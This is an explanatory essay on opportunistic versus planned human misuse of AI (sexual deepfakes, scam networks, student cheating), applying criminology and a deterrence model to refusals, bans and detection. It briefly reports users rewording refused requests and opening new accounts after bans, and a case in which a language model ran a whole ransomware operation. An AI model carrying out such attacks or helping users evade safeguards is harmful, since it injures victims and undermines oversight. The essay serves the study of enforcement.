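# Opportunistic and planned misuse of AI, and how each responds to enforcement

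## What separates opportunistic from planned misuse of AI?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of an AI system to cause harm. Its documented forms include fraud, blackmail, nonconsensual sexual images, covert propaganda and computer intrusion. Enforcement is everything companies and governments do to stop or punish misuse, from a chatbot's refusal of a request to a criminal prosecution. Some people misuse AI because a tool is at hand and the act is easy. Others set out to do harm, and look for another route when a company blocks them. A control that deters someone in the first group, such as a bored teenager, may hardly slow someone in the second, such as a criminal business.

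A student who has a classmate's photograph on a phone and impulsively asks a chatbot to undress her is misusing AI opportunistically. The student had not intended to do this an hour earlier and spends perhaps a minute on the request. An example of planned misuse is a fraud group that runs many accounts on the same chatbot for months to write romantic messages to strangers, translate the replies and forge documents. The group has staff, targets and a payroll, and would exist without the chatbot.

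The student's request is opportunistic misuse, which is harmful use of AI that someone begins with little preparation because an easy chance arose. The group's work is planned misuse, which serves a goal formed beforehand and has time, money or skill set aside for it. These terms describe acts, while "casual misuser" and "determined actor" describe those who commit them. A casual misuser is a person who invests little in misuse and whose misuse is mostly opportunistic. A determined actor is a person or group that keeps trying after a block and spends resources to do so.

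### Two ends of a scale

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten adults in Australia who had made and shared sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent). The interviewees used websites and "nudify" apps rather than chatbots. Several mentioned curiosity, and surprise at how easy it was. One found a site through Google and uploaded the picture. The sample was small and came from a recruitment company's database, so it cannot show how common these motives are, but the accounts do show that someone can commit this abuse with almost no preparation or skill.

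At the other end, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network whose ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Cambodia and which likely operated in or around the city of Poipet. The scammers invented dating profiles, investment experts and police officers, and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used ChatGPT to draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts and fines. The network plainly had its goal before it started using AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported this pattern more widely, finding that the groups OpenAI banned were repeatedly adding AI to work they already did.

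Most misuse probably falls between opportunistic and planned, because preparation comes in degrees. One of the men whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed had impersonated his former partner on three dating apps. He took photographs from the man's Facebook page, avoided any that people could trace back to himself, altered them with AI software and put the results in private folders for strangers to open. He prepared far more than people who were merely curious, though he used similar tools. Motives vary too. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports a survey in which people who had shared sexual deepfakes most often explained it as fun or a joke. Yet 26% of sharers and 22% of creators said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 20% of sharers and 12% of creators did it for money. Knowing that someone made a sexual deepfake therefore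 tells us very little about how planned the misuse was.

Nobody knows how AI misuse is distributed along the scale from opportunistic to planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

The word "opportunistic" can describe a method as well as a motive. OpenAI wrote that organised scammers "opportunistically" pick whichever story they think will work, moving between romance, gambling and fake police fines. This is still planned misuse, because the scammers plan their goal in advance and improvise only how they reach it.

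### Planning, persistence, skill and severity

Discussions of misuse often conflate four properties. Planning is what a person does before the act, and persistence is what they do after a refusal or a ban. Skill is technical ability, and severity is the amount of harm that results. A government hacking team may rate high on all four, which can lead people to infer one from another.

Technical skill and planning don't always go together. A skilled intruder might scan the internet for servers with a known flaw and break into whichever one is open. This person has no plan against any particular victim, and no reason to persist with a server whose owner has fixed the flaw. Someone with no technical ability, by contrast, might spend weeks planning a school attack that could do great harm, and ask a chatbot about weapons.

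In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The case clearly shows that severe harm doesn't require technical skill. It is weaker evidence about planning, because OpenAI has not said publicly how much of the attack, if any, the suspect prepared in ChatGPT.

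Misuse that takes little planning can also do severe harm. An image that takes a minute to make can reach everyone at a victim's workplace. One person whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed posted altered images of a former partner to WhatsApp groups, some with as many as 50 members.

Skill is becoming a less reliable guide to the other differences between opportunistic and planned misuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up familiar work and rarely to invent new attacks. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that the models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors", and describes a July 2026 case, JadePuffer, in which a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation (an attack that holds a victim's data or systems hostage for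 payment). If a model can supply the expertise, investigators can no longer treat a skilled attack as proof that the attacker is an expert or spent years preparing.

### Offender types from criminology

Criminologists sorted offenders along similar lines well before chatbots existed. Much of that work belongs to situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate setting to make offending harder, riskier or less rewarding. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, set out three "ideal types", simplified pictures of the offender on which different preventive measures are based.

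Antisocial predators decide to offend before they reach the scene. They have few moral scruples, know their trade and search for targets, so only measures that raise the effort and risk or cut the reward have much chance of stopping them. Mundane offenders are ordinary, mostly law-abiding people who cheat on their expenses or drive home drunk. They have consciences and a place in society to protect, so they need an excuse to offend. Because their readiness to offend is provisional, a rule or reminder that takes the excuse away may stop them even at the last moment. Provoked offenders react to something in the setting, such as an insult or pressure from friends, and the natural remedy is to remove the provocation. Cornish and Clarke compared these types to settings in a computer program, where the predator is the default and switching "moral scruples" on produces the mundane offender.

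The Cambodian scam network fits the predator type well as an organisation, but its individual workers fit less well. OpenAI found conversations about debt, detention and escape attempts, and warned that people who run scams can themselves be victims of trafficking. A worker coerced into running scams has no standing commitment to fraud. Officials who run a covert influence campaign for a government also fit poorly, since they may be salaried staff with conventional lives who regard the work as a duty.

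Many makers of sexual deepfakes resemble the mundane offender. One of the Australian interviewees had made fake sexual videos of male friends for stag parties and called them funny. Another described the praise he got from friends for his technique, and insisted that they "weren't, you know, anti-women". Cornish and Clarke had just this kind of excuse in mind. But most of their examples are offences that many people regard as minor, although they include drink-driving and sexual harassment, whereas a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim in front of family and colleagues. "Mundane" describes how the offender sees the act, which may be very different from how the victim sees it.

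A provocation can start an episode that then turns into planned misuse. The man with the three dating profiles was taking revenge after a break-up, which looks like provoked offending, but he took time and covered his tracks. Cornish and Clarke expected something like this, because they thought a provocation more often sets off someone already primed to react than creates a motive from nothing.

Cornish and Clarke also gave two warnings that apply to AI. The first is that an offence may look impulsive only because the observer sees the act and misses the decisions that led up to it. Seven of the ten people in the Australian interviews had also abused others with genuine sexual images, so the deepfake was not an isolated lapse for them. The second is that mundane offenders may offend persistently. The typology sorts people by conscience and by the source of their motive, while the scale from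 opportunistic to planned misuse sorts acts by preparation, so the two only partly overlap. The types are working assumptions that Cornish and Clarke drew from the practice of crime prevention, and nobody has yet used them to classify a large sample of AI misusers.

### Opportunity as a cause

Routine activity theory explains how offending can grow without any change in people's characters. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) says that a predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in time and space while no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the act, more often a neighbour or co-worker than a police officer. If targets multiply or guardians leave, crime can rise with no more offenders than before. Felson and Clarke illustrate this with burglary in the 1960s and 1970s, when televisions became light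 enough to carry and more homes stood empty during the day. The theory also gives a simple account of AI misuse in the case of the student and the photograph, where social media supplies the target, an app supplies the means, and no guardian is present.

The theory needs some adjustment online, where offender and victim don't have to be in the same place. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) argue that the theory's central lesson still holds: settings matter, and people who fit no "criminal profile" will offend in the right one. They count users who flag abusive content among a website's guardians. An AI model that refuses a request arguably acts as a guardian too.

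Some evidence suggests that this kind of offending extends well beyond committed criminals. In an earlier survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, around 8% of 6,109 respondents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share digitally altered sexual images of someone. That figure covers all digital alteration, with or without AI, and depends on respondents' willingness to admit what they did.

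### Where enforcement can act

A harmful use of AI passes through several stages, and a company or a state can step in at each of them:

- Access: a developer decides who can use a model at all, for instance by asking for payment or proof of identity, or by keeping the model on its own servers.
- Request: the model declines what the user asks for, which is a refusal.
- Output: a filter checks the text or image and blocks it before the user receives it.
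- Account: the company warns, suspends or bans the user.
- Distribution: social networks remove the material, and search engines or app shops stop listing the tools that make it.
- Prosecution: police investigate and courts punish.

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, arrange such measures along a "Misuse Chain" with three links: limits on the capability itself, efforts to contain the harm, and consequences for the person responsible. They point out that the earlier a measure acts, the more legitimate use it tends to obstruct. A model that produces no text about violence can't help a novelist write a violent scene, whereas a prosecution affects only the accused. But late measures may never be applied. According to a release that Medianet (2025) carried, none of the perpetrators in the Australian interviews had faced legal consequences.

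Deterrence keeps a person from acting through fear of the consequences, and it depends on how certain, severe and swift those consequences seem. Friction adds time, cost or effort before the act, such as a payment or an identity check, and it can work on someone who does not fear the consequences. Either may lead to displacement, in which offending moves to another place, time, method or tool after a control comes in. Felson and Clarke found that evaluations of situational prevention had usually detected little displacement, and never complete displacement, but their evidence is from 1998 and mostly concerns physical crime. Someone whom a chatbot refuses today can switch to a rival service, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

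### Inferring intent from behaviour

To match a control to a casual misuser or a determined actor, an AI company has to know which one it is dealing with, and it seldom does. It can see what users type and upload and how they use their accounts, but it has to infer their purpose. In *The PPOu Framework*, a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) note that the skills, resources and intentions of such people are all hard to establish. They add that observing real misuse helps but will miss people who want secrecy.

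Asking users for their reasons is also unreliable, because someone who wants malicious code can claim to be a student with a class project. *Magnet* (2026), a proposed detection method, therefore separates stated intent from capability and tracks what a user has gathered over many sessions. This makes a false excuse less useful, but someone must still decide whether a person who has assembled the parts of an attack is a criminal or a security tester.

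OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent, and that a message that looks harmless alone may look different within a longer pattern. Companies therefore add human judgement. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read flagged material in context.

Tumbler Ridge shows that the result can still be uncertain. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then banned it. The reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not contact the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, on the grounds that a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account to the police under the new rules. OpenAI discovered a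 second account only after the suspect's name became public. O'Leary did not say when the suspect had opened it, so it is unclear whether this was ban evasion (returning to a service through another account after a ban).

The most useful information for telling the two apart often comes after enforcement has begun. A user who asks for one undressed photograph, is refused and closes the app has behaved like a casual misuser, while one who rewords the request twenty times and then registers under a new name has behaved like a determined actor. Either inference can be wrong, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes spans several AI models, so a user who goes quiet may have given up or may have moved to another service. A casual misuser may also come back if opening a new account takes only a minute.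 A return is therefore stronger evidence of determination when a new account requires a fresh phone number and a payment card than when it requires only an email address.

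## Whom does the threat of a penalty deter?

Economists usually treat deterrence as a choice. A person compares what an offence will bring with what it may cost, and goes ahead if the benefit is larger. Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in 1968, and a simple version of it is enough to show why a penalty that stops one misuser can leave another unmoved. A person offends if

B > e + d·p·S

Here B is the benefit the person expects, which might be money, revenge or amusement. The effort of carrying out the act is e, which the person expends immediately and every time. S is the size of the penalty, and p is the person's estimate of the chance of receiving it, which may be far from the true chance. Penalties usually arrive later than benefits, so d discounts them for delay. If d is 0.5, for example, a future penalty weighs half as much as an immediate one.

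Different kinds of enforcement change different terms. An identity check raises e. Better detection raises p if users know about it. A new criminal law, such as the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 against publishing sexual deepfakes, raises S. Banning a user within minutes instead of months raises d. A ban is also a penalty, though S may be close to zero if the user can immediately open another account.

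### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A casual misuser wants a fake picture for a joke and values it at 10. Making it takes 2 units of effort. The person thinks there is a 1% chance of a penalty of 100, and discounts that penalty by half because it would come later. A determined actor, such as a fraud group, expects a benefit of 1,000 and barely discounts the future.

| Person and situation | B | e | d·p·S | Total cost | Offends? |
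|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser at the start | 10 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Casual misuser, penalty doubled | 10 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 200 = 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Casual misuser, ten more units of effort | 10 | 12 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 | 12.5 | No |
| Determined actor, same extra effort | 1,000 | 12 | 0.95 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.95 | 12.95 | Yes |
| Determined actor, penalty of 3,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.95 × 0.01 × 3,000 = 28.5 | 40.5 | Yes |
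| Determined actor, penalty of 3,000 and a 50% chance of it | 1,000 | 12 | 0.95 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,425 | 1,437 | No |

Doubling the penalty doesn't deter the casual misuser, who multiplies it by a 1% chance of punishment and then halves the result. The penalty would have to grow sixteenfold to cancel out the gain. Ten more units of effort would be enough, because effort isn't discounted in this way. The extra effort has little effect on the fraud group. A heavy penalty alone doesn't deter the group either. With S at 3,000, it would be deterred only if it thought its chance of being punished was above about 35%.

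So a casual misuser can be easy to stop but still hard to deter, though this depends on the numbers. A teacher who would lose a career over the same picture might put the penalty at 10,000. Even a 1% chance of that penalty, halved for delay, counts as 50, which easily outweighs a benefit of 10.

### Why neither group has one fixed elasticity

Researchers often summarise how strongly people respond to enforcement with a deterrence elasticity, the percentage change in offences for a 1% change in the risk or size of a penalty. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 1% increase in the penalty reduces offences by 0.5%. The model doesn't imply one fixed elasticity for casual misusers and another for determined actors. A small change in a penalty affects only people who are close to indifferent between offending and not offending, and the number of such people depends on everything else in the formula.

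Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100,000 potential casual misusers each face an expected penalty, d·p·S, of 0.5, and that their net benefits (benefit minus effort) are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The 95,000 whose net benefit is above 0.5 offend. If the penalty rises by 1%, the expected penalty becomes 0.505 and only 50 of them stop, an elasticity of about −0.05.

Now a company adds an identity check that takes everyone 8 more units of effort. Net benefits then run from −8 to 2, and 15,000 people still offend. The same 1% increase in the penalty again stops 50 people, but out of far fewer offenders, so the elasticity is now about −0.33. The people and the penalty are the same as before, but friction has removed most of the offenders who were far from indifference, so a larger share of those who remain are close to it.

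Determined actors can be unresponsive or extremely responsive to a higher penalty, depending on how large the expected penalty already is. Suppose 1,000 groups have net benefits spread evenly between 900 and 1,100. At an expected penalty of 28.5, a 1% increase stops none of them, so the elasticity is zero. At an expected penalty of 950, a quarter have already given up, and a 1% increase stops about 48 of the remaining 750, an elasticity of about −6.

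In general, the elasticity is −c·f(c)/G(c), where c is the expected penalty d·p·S, f(c) is the density of people whose net benefit is exactly c, and G(c) is the share whose net benefit is higher. An estimate from one population under one level of enforcement therefore provides little information about the elasticity in another population, or even in the same one after enforcement changes.

### Certainty, severity and swiftness

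In the formula, p and S are interchangeable, because doubling either doubles the expected penalty. Real offenders don't seem to treat them as equal. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find deterrent effects, whereas studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find at most a modest effect.

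The chance of a penalty is the chance that someone catches the offender multiplied by the chance that punishment follows. Nagin later narrowed the claim to the first of these, arguing in a chapter also called *Deterrence* that the evidence favours the certainty of apprehension over the severity of what follows. If the same holds for AI misuse, a company gains more by catching a larger share of misusers, and letting them know it, than by imposing harsher penalties on the few it catches. This is an inference from police work, however, and should be treated with caution.

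The certainty of punishment might matter more than its severity for at least two reasons. The last year of a long sentence is many years away, so even a person who discounts the future only slightly will give it little weight. And much of the harm from getting caught, such as shame or the loss of a job, does not depend on the length of the sentence. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drink-driving. They found that consequences outside the law deterred at least as much as legal ones, and that certainty was a far more robust deterrent than severity.

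Economists have reached a similar view from crime statistics. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research, mostly from the previous twenty years, and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Chalfin and McCrary's own estimate for policing, from a separate study of medium and large US cities between 1960 and 2010, is an elasticity of roughly −0.5. They weighted crimes by their cost, so that a murder counts for far more than a stolen bicycle, and corrected for errors in the recorded number of police. On this estimate, a city that employs 10% more officers can expect the total cost of its crime to fall by about 5%. This is not an elasticity for p, because extra officers also lock up people who would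 otherwise have offended again, and a 10% larger force need not raise the risk that offenders perceive by 10%.

Estimates for sentence length are harder to interpret. An Italian clemency released prisoners early and suspended the rest of their sentences, but a new offence could bring the suspended part back into force. Prisoners with 10% more suspended time had 7.4% fewer convictions, an elasticity of −0.74. This could reflect strong deterrence by longer sentences, but Coefficient Giving, a US grant-making organisation, points out that prisoners with less suspended time had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons before release. If prison itself made people more likely to offend, the figure would partly reflect that effect rather than fear of going back.

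There is less evidence on swiftness, and it is less consistent. NSI (2024), a US research firm, reviewed research on perceived penalties and ranked certainty first, swiftness second and severity last. But in the Arizona survey, changes in certainty and severity predicted whether students would offend, and changes in swiftness did not. A company can suspend an AI account within minutes, and courts almost never act that fast, so neither result is much of a guide to AI services.

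These estimates also come mainly from ordinary crime. Raskolnikov (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, criticised the deterrence literature for concentrating on street crime and warned that it may be reinforcing the same bias in American law enforcement. A burglar at a house can see a passing patrol, but someone misusing an AI model at home sees no comparable sign of risk. The finding that certainty of punishment matters more than severity probably still applies to AI misuse, because it fits how people generally think about distant and unlikely events, but the specific numbers probably don't.

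A low starting risk of detection might even help deterrence. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Steven Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If so, a small increase in a very low perceived chance of detection could have a large effect on behaviour, and a few well-publicised bans might deter more people than the true odds would justify. In the worked example, however, the perceived chance would have to rise from 1% to 16% before the casual misuser stopped, so such bans would work mainly on people who were already wavering.

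### Are impulsive people harder to deter?

Opportunistic misuse is often impulsive, so it matters whether penalties deter impulsive people at all. *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 2004) explains that criminological theories disagree on this. Classical deterrence theorists assumed that penalties deter everyone equally. Self-control theorists expected penalties to have less effect on people prone to crime, because they focus on the present and have less of a career or reputation to lose.

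Other writers expected the opposite, reasoning that people with firm morals never weigh the penalty against the gain. Wright and colleagues compare them to vegetarians, who won't buy prime rib however cheap it gets. A fourth possibility is that penalties deter only "marginal offenders", who are committed neither to obeying the law nor to breaking it.

A delayed penalty can fail to deter in two ways. Someone may think about the penalty but give it little weight, which a low d represents. Or they may not think about it at all, in which case neither p nor S enters the decision and the formula doesn't describe it. A faster penalty helps with the first problem but does little for the second. *Time and Punishment* (Nagin and Pogarsky, 2004) likewise examined two theories of why deterrence fails when the rewards of crime come before its costs.

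The Arizona survey gave some support to the self-control theorists. Nagin and Pogarsky reported that severity mattered less to students who were more focused on the present, but Wright and colleagues were more sceptical of the same results. The effect of severity was about four times as large among strongly future-oriented students as among present-oriented ones, but the tests of whether orientation changed the effect were not statistically significant. With 252 students, a difference that large could easily be real and still miss significance, or could easily arise by chance.

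In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) tried to sort people by whether threats affect them. He asked 412 undergraduates how likely they would be to drive home after drinking, and how likely if there were no chance of getting caught. "Acute conformists" obey out of moral obligation whatever the risk. "Deterrable" students said they would be more likely to drive if the risk disappeared. "Incorrigible" students said they were at least 50% likely to drive, and removing the risk didn't change their answer.

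Pogarsky classed 62% of the students as deterrable, and the other 38% seemed unresponsive to the threat of punishment. Past drink-driving was most common among the incorrigible students and least common among the conformists. Deterrable students were less willing to drive after drinking if they saw punishment as more certain or more severe, but neither perception had any effect on the incorrigible students.

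That last result is less informative than it seems. Wright and colleagues objected that Pogarsky had defined his groups by how they responded to the threat of getting caught, so it was unsurprising that their responses differed. The incorrigible students were also no more impulsive than the others, so their responses can't show how impulsive people react.

Another problem with the word "incorrigible" is that, in the choice model, whether it applies to a person depends on the level of enforcement they face. Pogarsky's test in effect sets p to zero and checks whether the decision changes. The casual misuser in the worked example would offend with a 1% risk or with none, and so counts as incorrigible, even though ten units of effort would stop them. The fraud group also counts as incorrigible when p is 1%, but not when p is 50% and S is 3,000. The same person may also belong in a different category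 for a different offence. Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018), in *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons and allowed for this by classifying each person separately for drink-driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery.

### The Dunedin study

Wright and colleagues wanted evidence about real offences by a wider range of people. They used a study that began with 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973 and followed them to the age of 26. Parents, teachers, trained observers and the participants themselves had rated the participants' self-control throughout childhood and adolescence. At 18 and 21, participants also rated how much they broke the law compared with other people their age.

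To measure perceived risk, interviewers asked how many times participants would get caught if they committed a given crime, such as shoplifting or burglary, on ten different days. They also asked whether participants would lose a partner, a job, or the respect of friends and family. At 26, participants reported which of 48 illegal acts they had committed in the past year.

People who thought they were more likely to get caught reported committing fewer kinds of crime, and this association was strongest among those most prone to crime. In the quarter of participants who rated themselves most criminal, those who saw the lowest risk of getting caught reported an average of 7.5 kinds of crime, and those who saw the highest risk reported about half as many, 3.9. In the quarter who rated themselves least criminal, the average was just above one at every level of perceived risk, and differed by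 less than a tenth between the lowest and highest levels.

The results for self-control were similar. Among participants with very low self-control, a one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived risk of getting caught was associated with 0.87 fewer kinds of crime. The figure was 0.55 at the median and 0.13 among people with very high self-control, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was fairly robust. Of 24 additional tests using other statistical methods and crime at age 21, 22 were significant in the expected direction. Wright and colleagues found no sign that people in the middle of the range responded most.

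These results count against the idea that impulsive people ignore penalties, but they don't prove that raising the perceived risk would reduce their offending. The study observed people's beliefs without changing them, and success at crime may itself lower a person's estimate of the risk. Schubert and Mulvey's *On Deterrence* describes evidence of this in a sample of young offenders, who lowered their estimates when their offences went undetected. If the same happened in Dunedin, frequent offenders who had got away with it would report both a low risk and a lot of crime. This would exaggerate the deterrent effect, most of all among the crime-prone, because they had the most experience to learn from. Wright and colleagues measured perceived risk years before the crimes at age 26, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since many of the same people had been offending all along.

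### How the findings could fit together

Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. University students have already shown that they can work towards distant goals, so a student sample contains few of the most impulsive people. Wright and colleagues suspect that such samples consist largely of marginal offenders, at least for offences such as drink-driving. In a hypothetical scenario, respondents also read about a penalty that they might never have thought of otherwise. They face no consequences for saying that they would offend regardless, so if people prone to crime like to boast, they will look less deterrable on a questionnaire than they are in real life.

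The studies also measured different things under similar names. Impulsivity, focus on the present, past offending and a high stated intention to offend overlap only loosely. In one student sample that Wright and colleagues discuss, impulsivity correlated with prior offending at only 0.23. Studies that separate the certainty of punishment from its severity also conflict. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety found that prisoners responded more to certainty and students more to severity in a price-fixing game. Alex Piquero and Pogarsky found nearly the reverse in a student survey, where impulsive people responded to severity and less impulsive people to certainty.

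Interviews with active criminals suggest that deterrence may affect some decisions and not others. More than half of 113 California robbers said they did no planning before their last crime, and about two thirds of a sample of burglars in St. Louis avoided thinking about getting caught. Yet the fear of going back to prison was one of the main reasons persistent thieves eventually gave up crime. An offender can ignore the risk on a particular night and still quit after years of facing it. Wright and colleagues seem right to cite this research as evidence that active offenders pay attention to penalties some of the time.

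None of this evidence applies neatly to AI misuse. The impulsive, crime-prone people in Dunedin resemble frequent casual misusers of AI rather than determined actors. A scam company plans months ahead, which implies a d close to 1, and an ordinary birth cohort of about a thousand people would contain very few professional fraudsters. The choice model suggests that penalties can deter such actors if they are large and likely enough. The evidence suggests that many casual misusers would respond to a risk they believed in, though they may not believe there is one.

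### Do AI users know the chance of detection?

Surveys of university students are one way to study whom penalties deter, because cheating on coursework is common and carries a penalty, though it is mild misuse compared with fraud or sexual deepfakes. In a survey described in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 66% of students thought a university would be likely to catch someone who submitted work created entirely by AI. Only 24% considered this "very likely", and 23% thought the work would probably go undetected. Of all the students, 13% said they had used AI to produce sections of graded work.

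Most of these students evidently think the risk is substantial, far higher than the 1% in the worked example. But the question was about "someone" handing in a wholly AI-made essay, and a student who has generated two paragraphs may expect a much lower risk. "Likely" is also hard to turn into a value of p. Researchers could get a number by adapting the Dunedin question about ten different days to AI misuse, which would be easy to do.

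Students who follow the rules worry about penalties too. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports that three-quarters of UK students who use AI feel stressed about detection software wrongly flagging their work as cheating. YouGov conducted the poll for Studiosity, a student support company, as part of an international survey. Canadian University Dubai's *Scared of tech?* (2026) reports that the survey received 10,330 responses in total and that 81% of students in the United Arab Emirates felt the same stress.

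False accusations are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If an honest person faces a chance q of the same penalty, only the extra risk from offending can deter, and the condition becomes B > e + d·(p − q)·S. For the casual misuser in the earlier example, with S at 100 and d at 0.5, the expected penalty without false accusations is 15 if p is 30%, which is enough to stop someone whose net benefit is 8. If honest users face a 20% risk, offending adds only 5 to the expected penalty, and the same person goes ahead. The polls measured stress, not perceived probability, so they can't be used to estimate how large students think q is.

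Surveys of this kind may also understate misuse. KQED, a US public broadcaster, reported on research suggesting that students hide their use of AI even in anonymous surveys because they don't want to seem lazy or dishonest. One respondent thought others were hiding it for fear of being caught and possibly expelled. If so, a survey could show less misuse among people who fear detection only because they are less willing to admit it.

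Users of commercial AI services probably know even less about their risk than students do, because much of the enforcement is hidden. Users notice a refusal or a suspended account, but they can't see a classifier scoring their messages or a reviewer deciding whether to call the police. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) sorts social networks' measures partly by visibility. Suspensions and warnings are highly visible, while downranking, which makes a post appear to fewer people, usually goes unnoticed. Karami did not test how well any of these measures work, but visibility is clearly necessary for deterrence, because a hidden filter can block a harmful image without giving its maker any reason to expect a penalty next time.

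Without better information, people judge the risk of being caught from experience. The young offenders whom Schubert and Mulvey describe raised their estimates of that risk by only about 5% on average after each arrest. A person who makes twenty sexual deepfakes without consequence has good reason to conclude that the risk is negligible, even if a company is recording every request and will ban the account a month later.

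## Does making misuse harder reduce casual misuse?

Friction works whether or not a user expects to be caught. A payment page delays someone who has made twenty sexual deepfakes without consequence as much as it delays a beginner. Such friction is a tool of situational crime prevention. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives the definition by Ronald Clarke, the main architect of the approach, in which each measure targets a highly specific form of crime and changes the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible.

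By that standard, "AI misuse" is far too broad a target. Using a chatbot to undress a stranger in a photograph has about the right scope, because nearly everyone who does it follows the same few steps and a company can change any of them.

### Five ways to change the setting

Cornish and Clarke sorted preventive measures into 25 techniques under five headings, one for each way that changing the setting might stop an offence. The table pairs examples from ordinary crime with controls an AI company could use.

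| Mechanism | Ordinary crime | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | Steering locks on cars | Payment before a user can edit photographs |
| More risk | Cameras at traffic lights | Telling users that the service links every image to a verified account |
| Less reward | Shop tags that stain stolen clothes with ink | Digital fingerprints that let social networks block a known sexual deepfake |
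| Less provocation | Orderly taxi queues late at night | Private replies to image requests, so that other users have nothing to copy |
| Fewer excuses | Roadside signs that show drivers their speed | A rule beside the upload button against sexualising pictures of real people |

Effort, risk and reward are terms in the choice model, but criminologists disagree about where the other two belong. Cornish and Clarke treat guilt as one more drawback that the offender weighs, while others see moral and emotional pressures as separate causes. Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley have also argued that taking away the resources a crime requires is a separate mechanism, as when householders lock up a ladder that a burglar could use. A chatbot's refusal fits this mechanism best, because it withholds a tool without changing the user's wish or the risk of punishment.

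Clarke later reworded the headings to refer to *perceived* effort and risk. A study of burglary in three South Wales villages illustrates why. Police went door to door persuading residents to mark their property, the local media covered the scheme heavily, and burglary fell. Laycock, the criminologist who studied the scheme, attributed the fall to the publicity, which had convinced local burglars that the marks were effective, although their real chance of getting caught had not risen. The effect of a new control on an AI service is similarly hard to separate from the effect of publicity, because companies usually announce their controls while the press is writing about the abuse.

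A small obstacle can reduce a behaviour overall or merely redirect it. Between the late 1950s and the 1970s, natural gas replaced the toxic gas that British homes had used for heating and cooking. Suicides by gas almost disappeared, and total suicides fell substantially. Other methods remained available, but many people evidently did not turn to them, even though few decisions are more serious. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew expected the same to hold for crime, where motives are usually shallower.

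Steering locks were less successful at first. Britain required them on new cars from January 1971. In figures for London comparing 1969 with 1973, thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed (917 and 918). Older cars without the locks were as easy to steal as before, and were often parked on the same street. A control on one AI product may fail in the same way if people can easily switch to another that is just as easy to misuse.

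### Cheating with AI at university

In *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks*, Birks and Clare (2023) applied the five mechanisms to students who hand in AI-written work. They point out that most academic misconduct is relatively minor, such as a missing citation, and that students cheat more when the assessment gives them more opportunity. Take-home exams and unsupervised online quizzes attract more cheating than supervised exams on campus. This misuse is largely opportunistic, and the opportunity depends on how the university designs its assessments.

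A single take-home essay illustrates their proposals. Before students start, the lecturer sets a new question and offers a choice of topics, because a student who finds the only topic dull has one more reason to have a chatbot write the essay. Practice and support reduce stress, which can also lead students to use a chatbot. The university also publishes a clear rule on which uses of AI it allows, so students can't say they didn't know.

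Students submit early drafts as they write, or work in an online editor that records pasted text, deletions and time spent. Cheating then takes more effort, because a student has to fake a writing history as well as an essay. Each student also signs a declaration on submission that the work is authentic.

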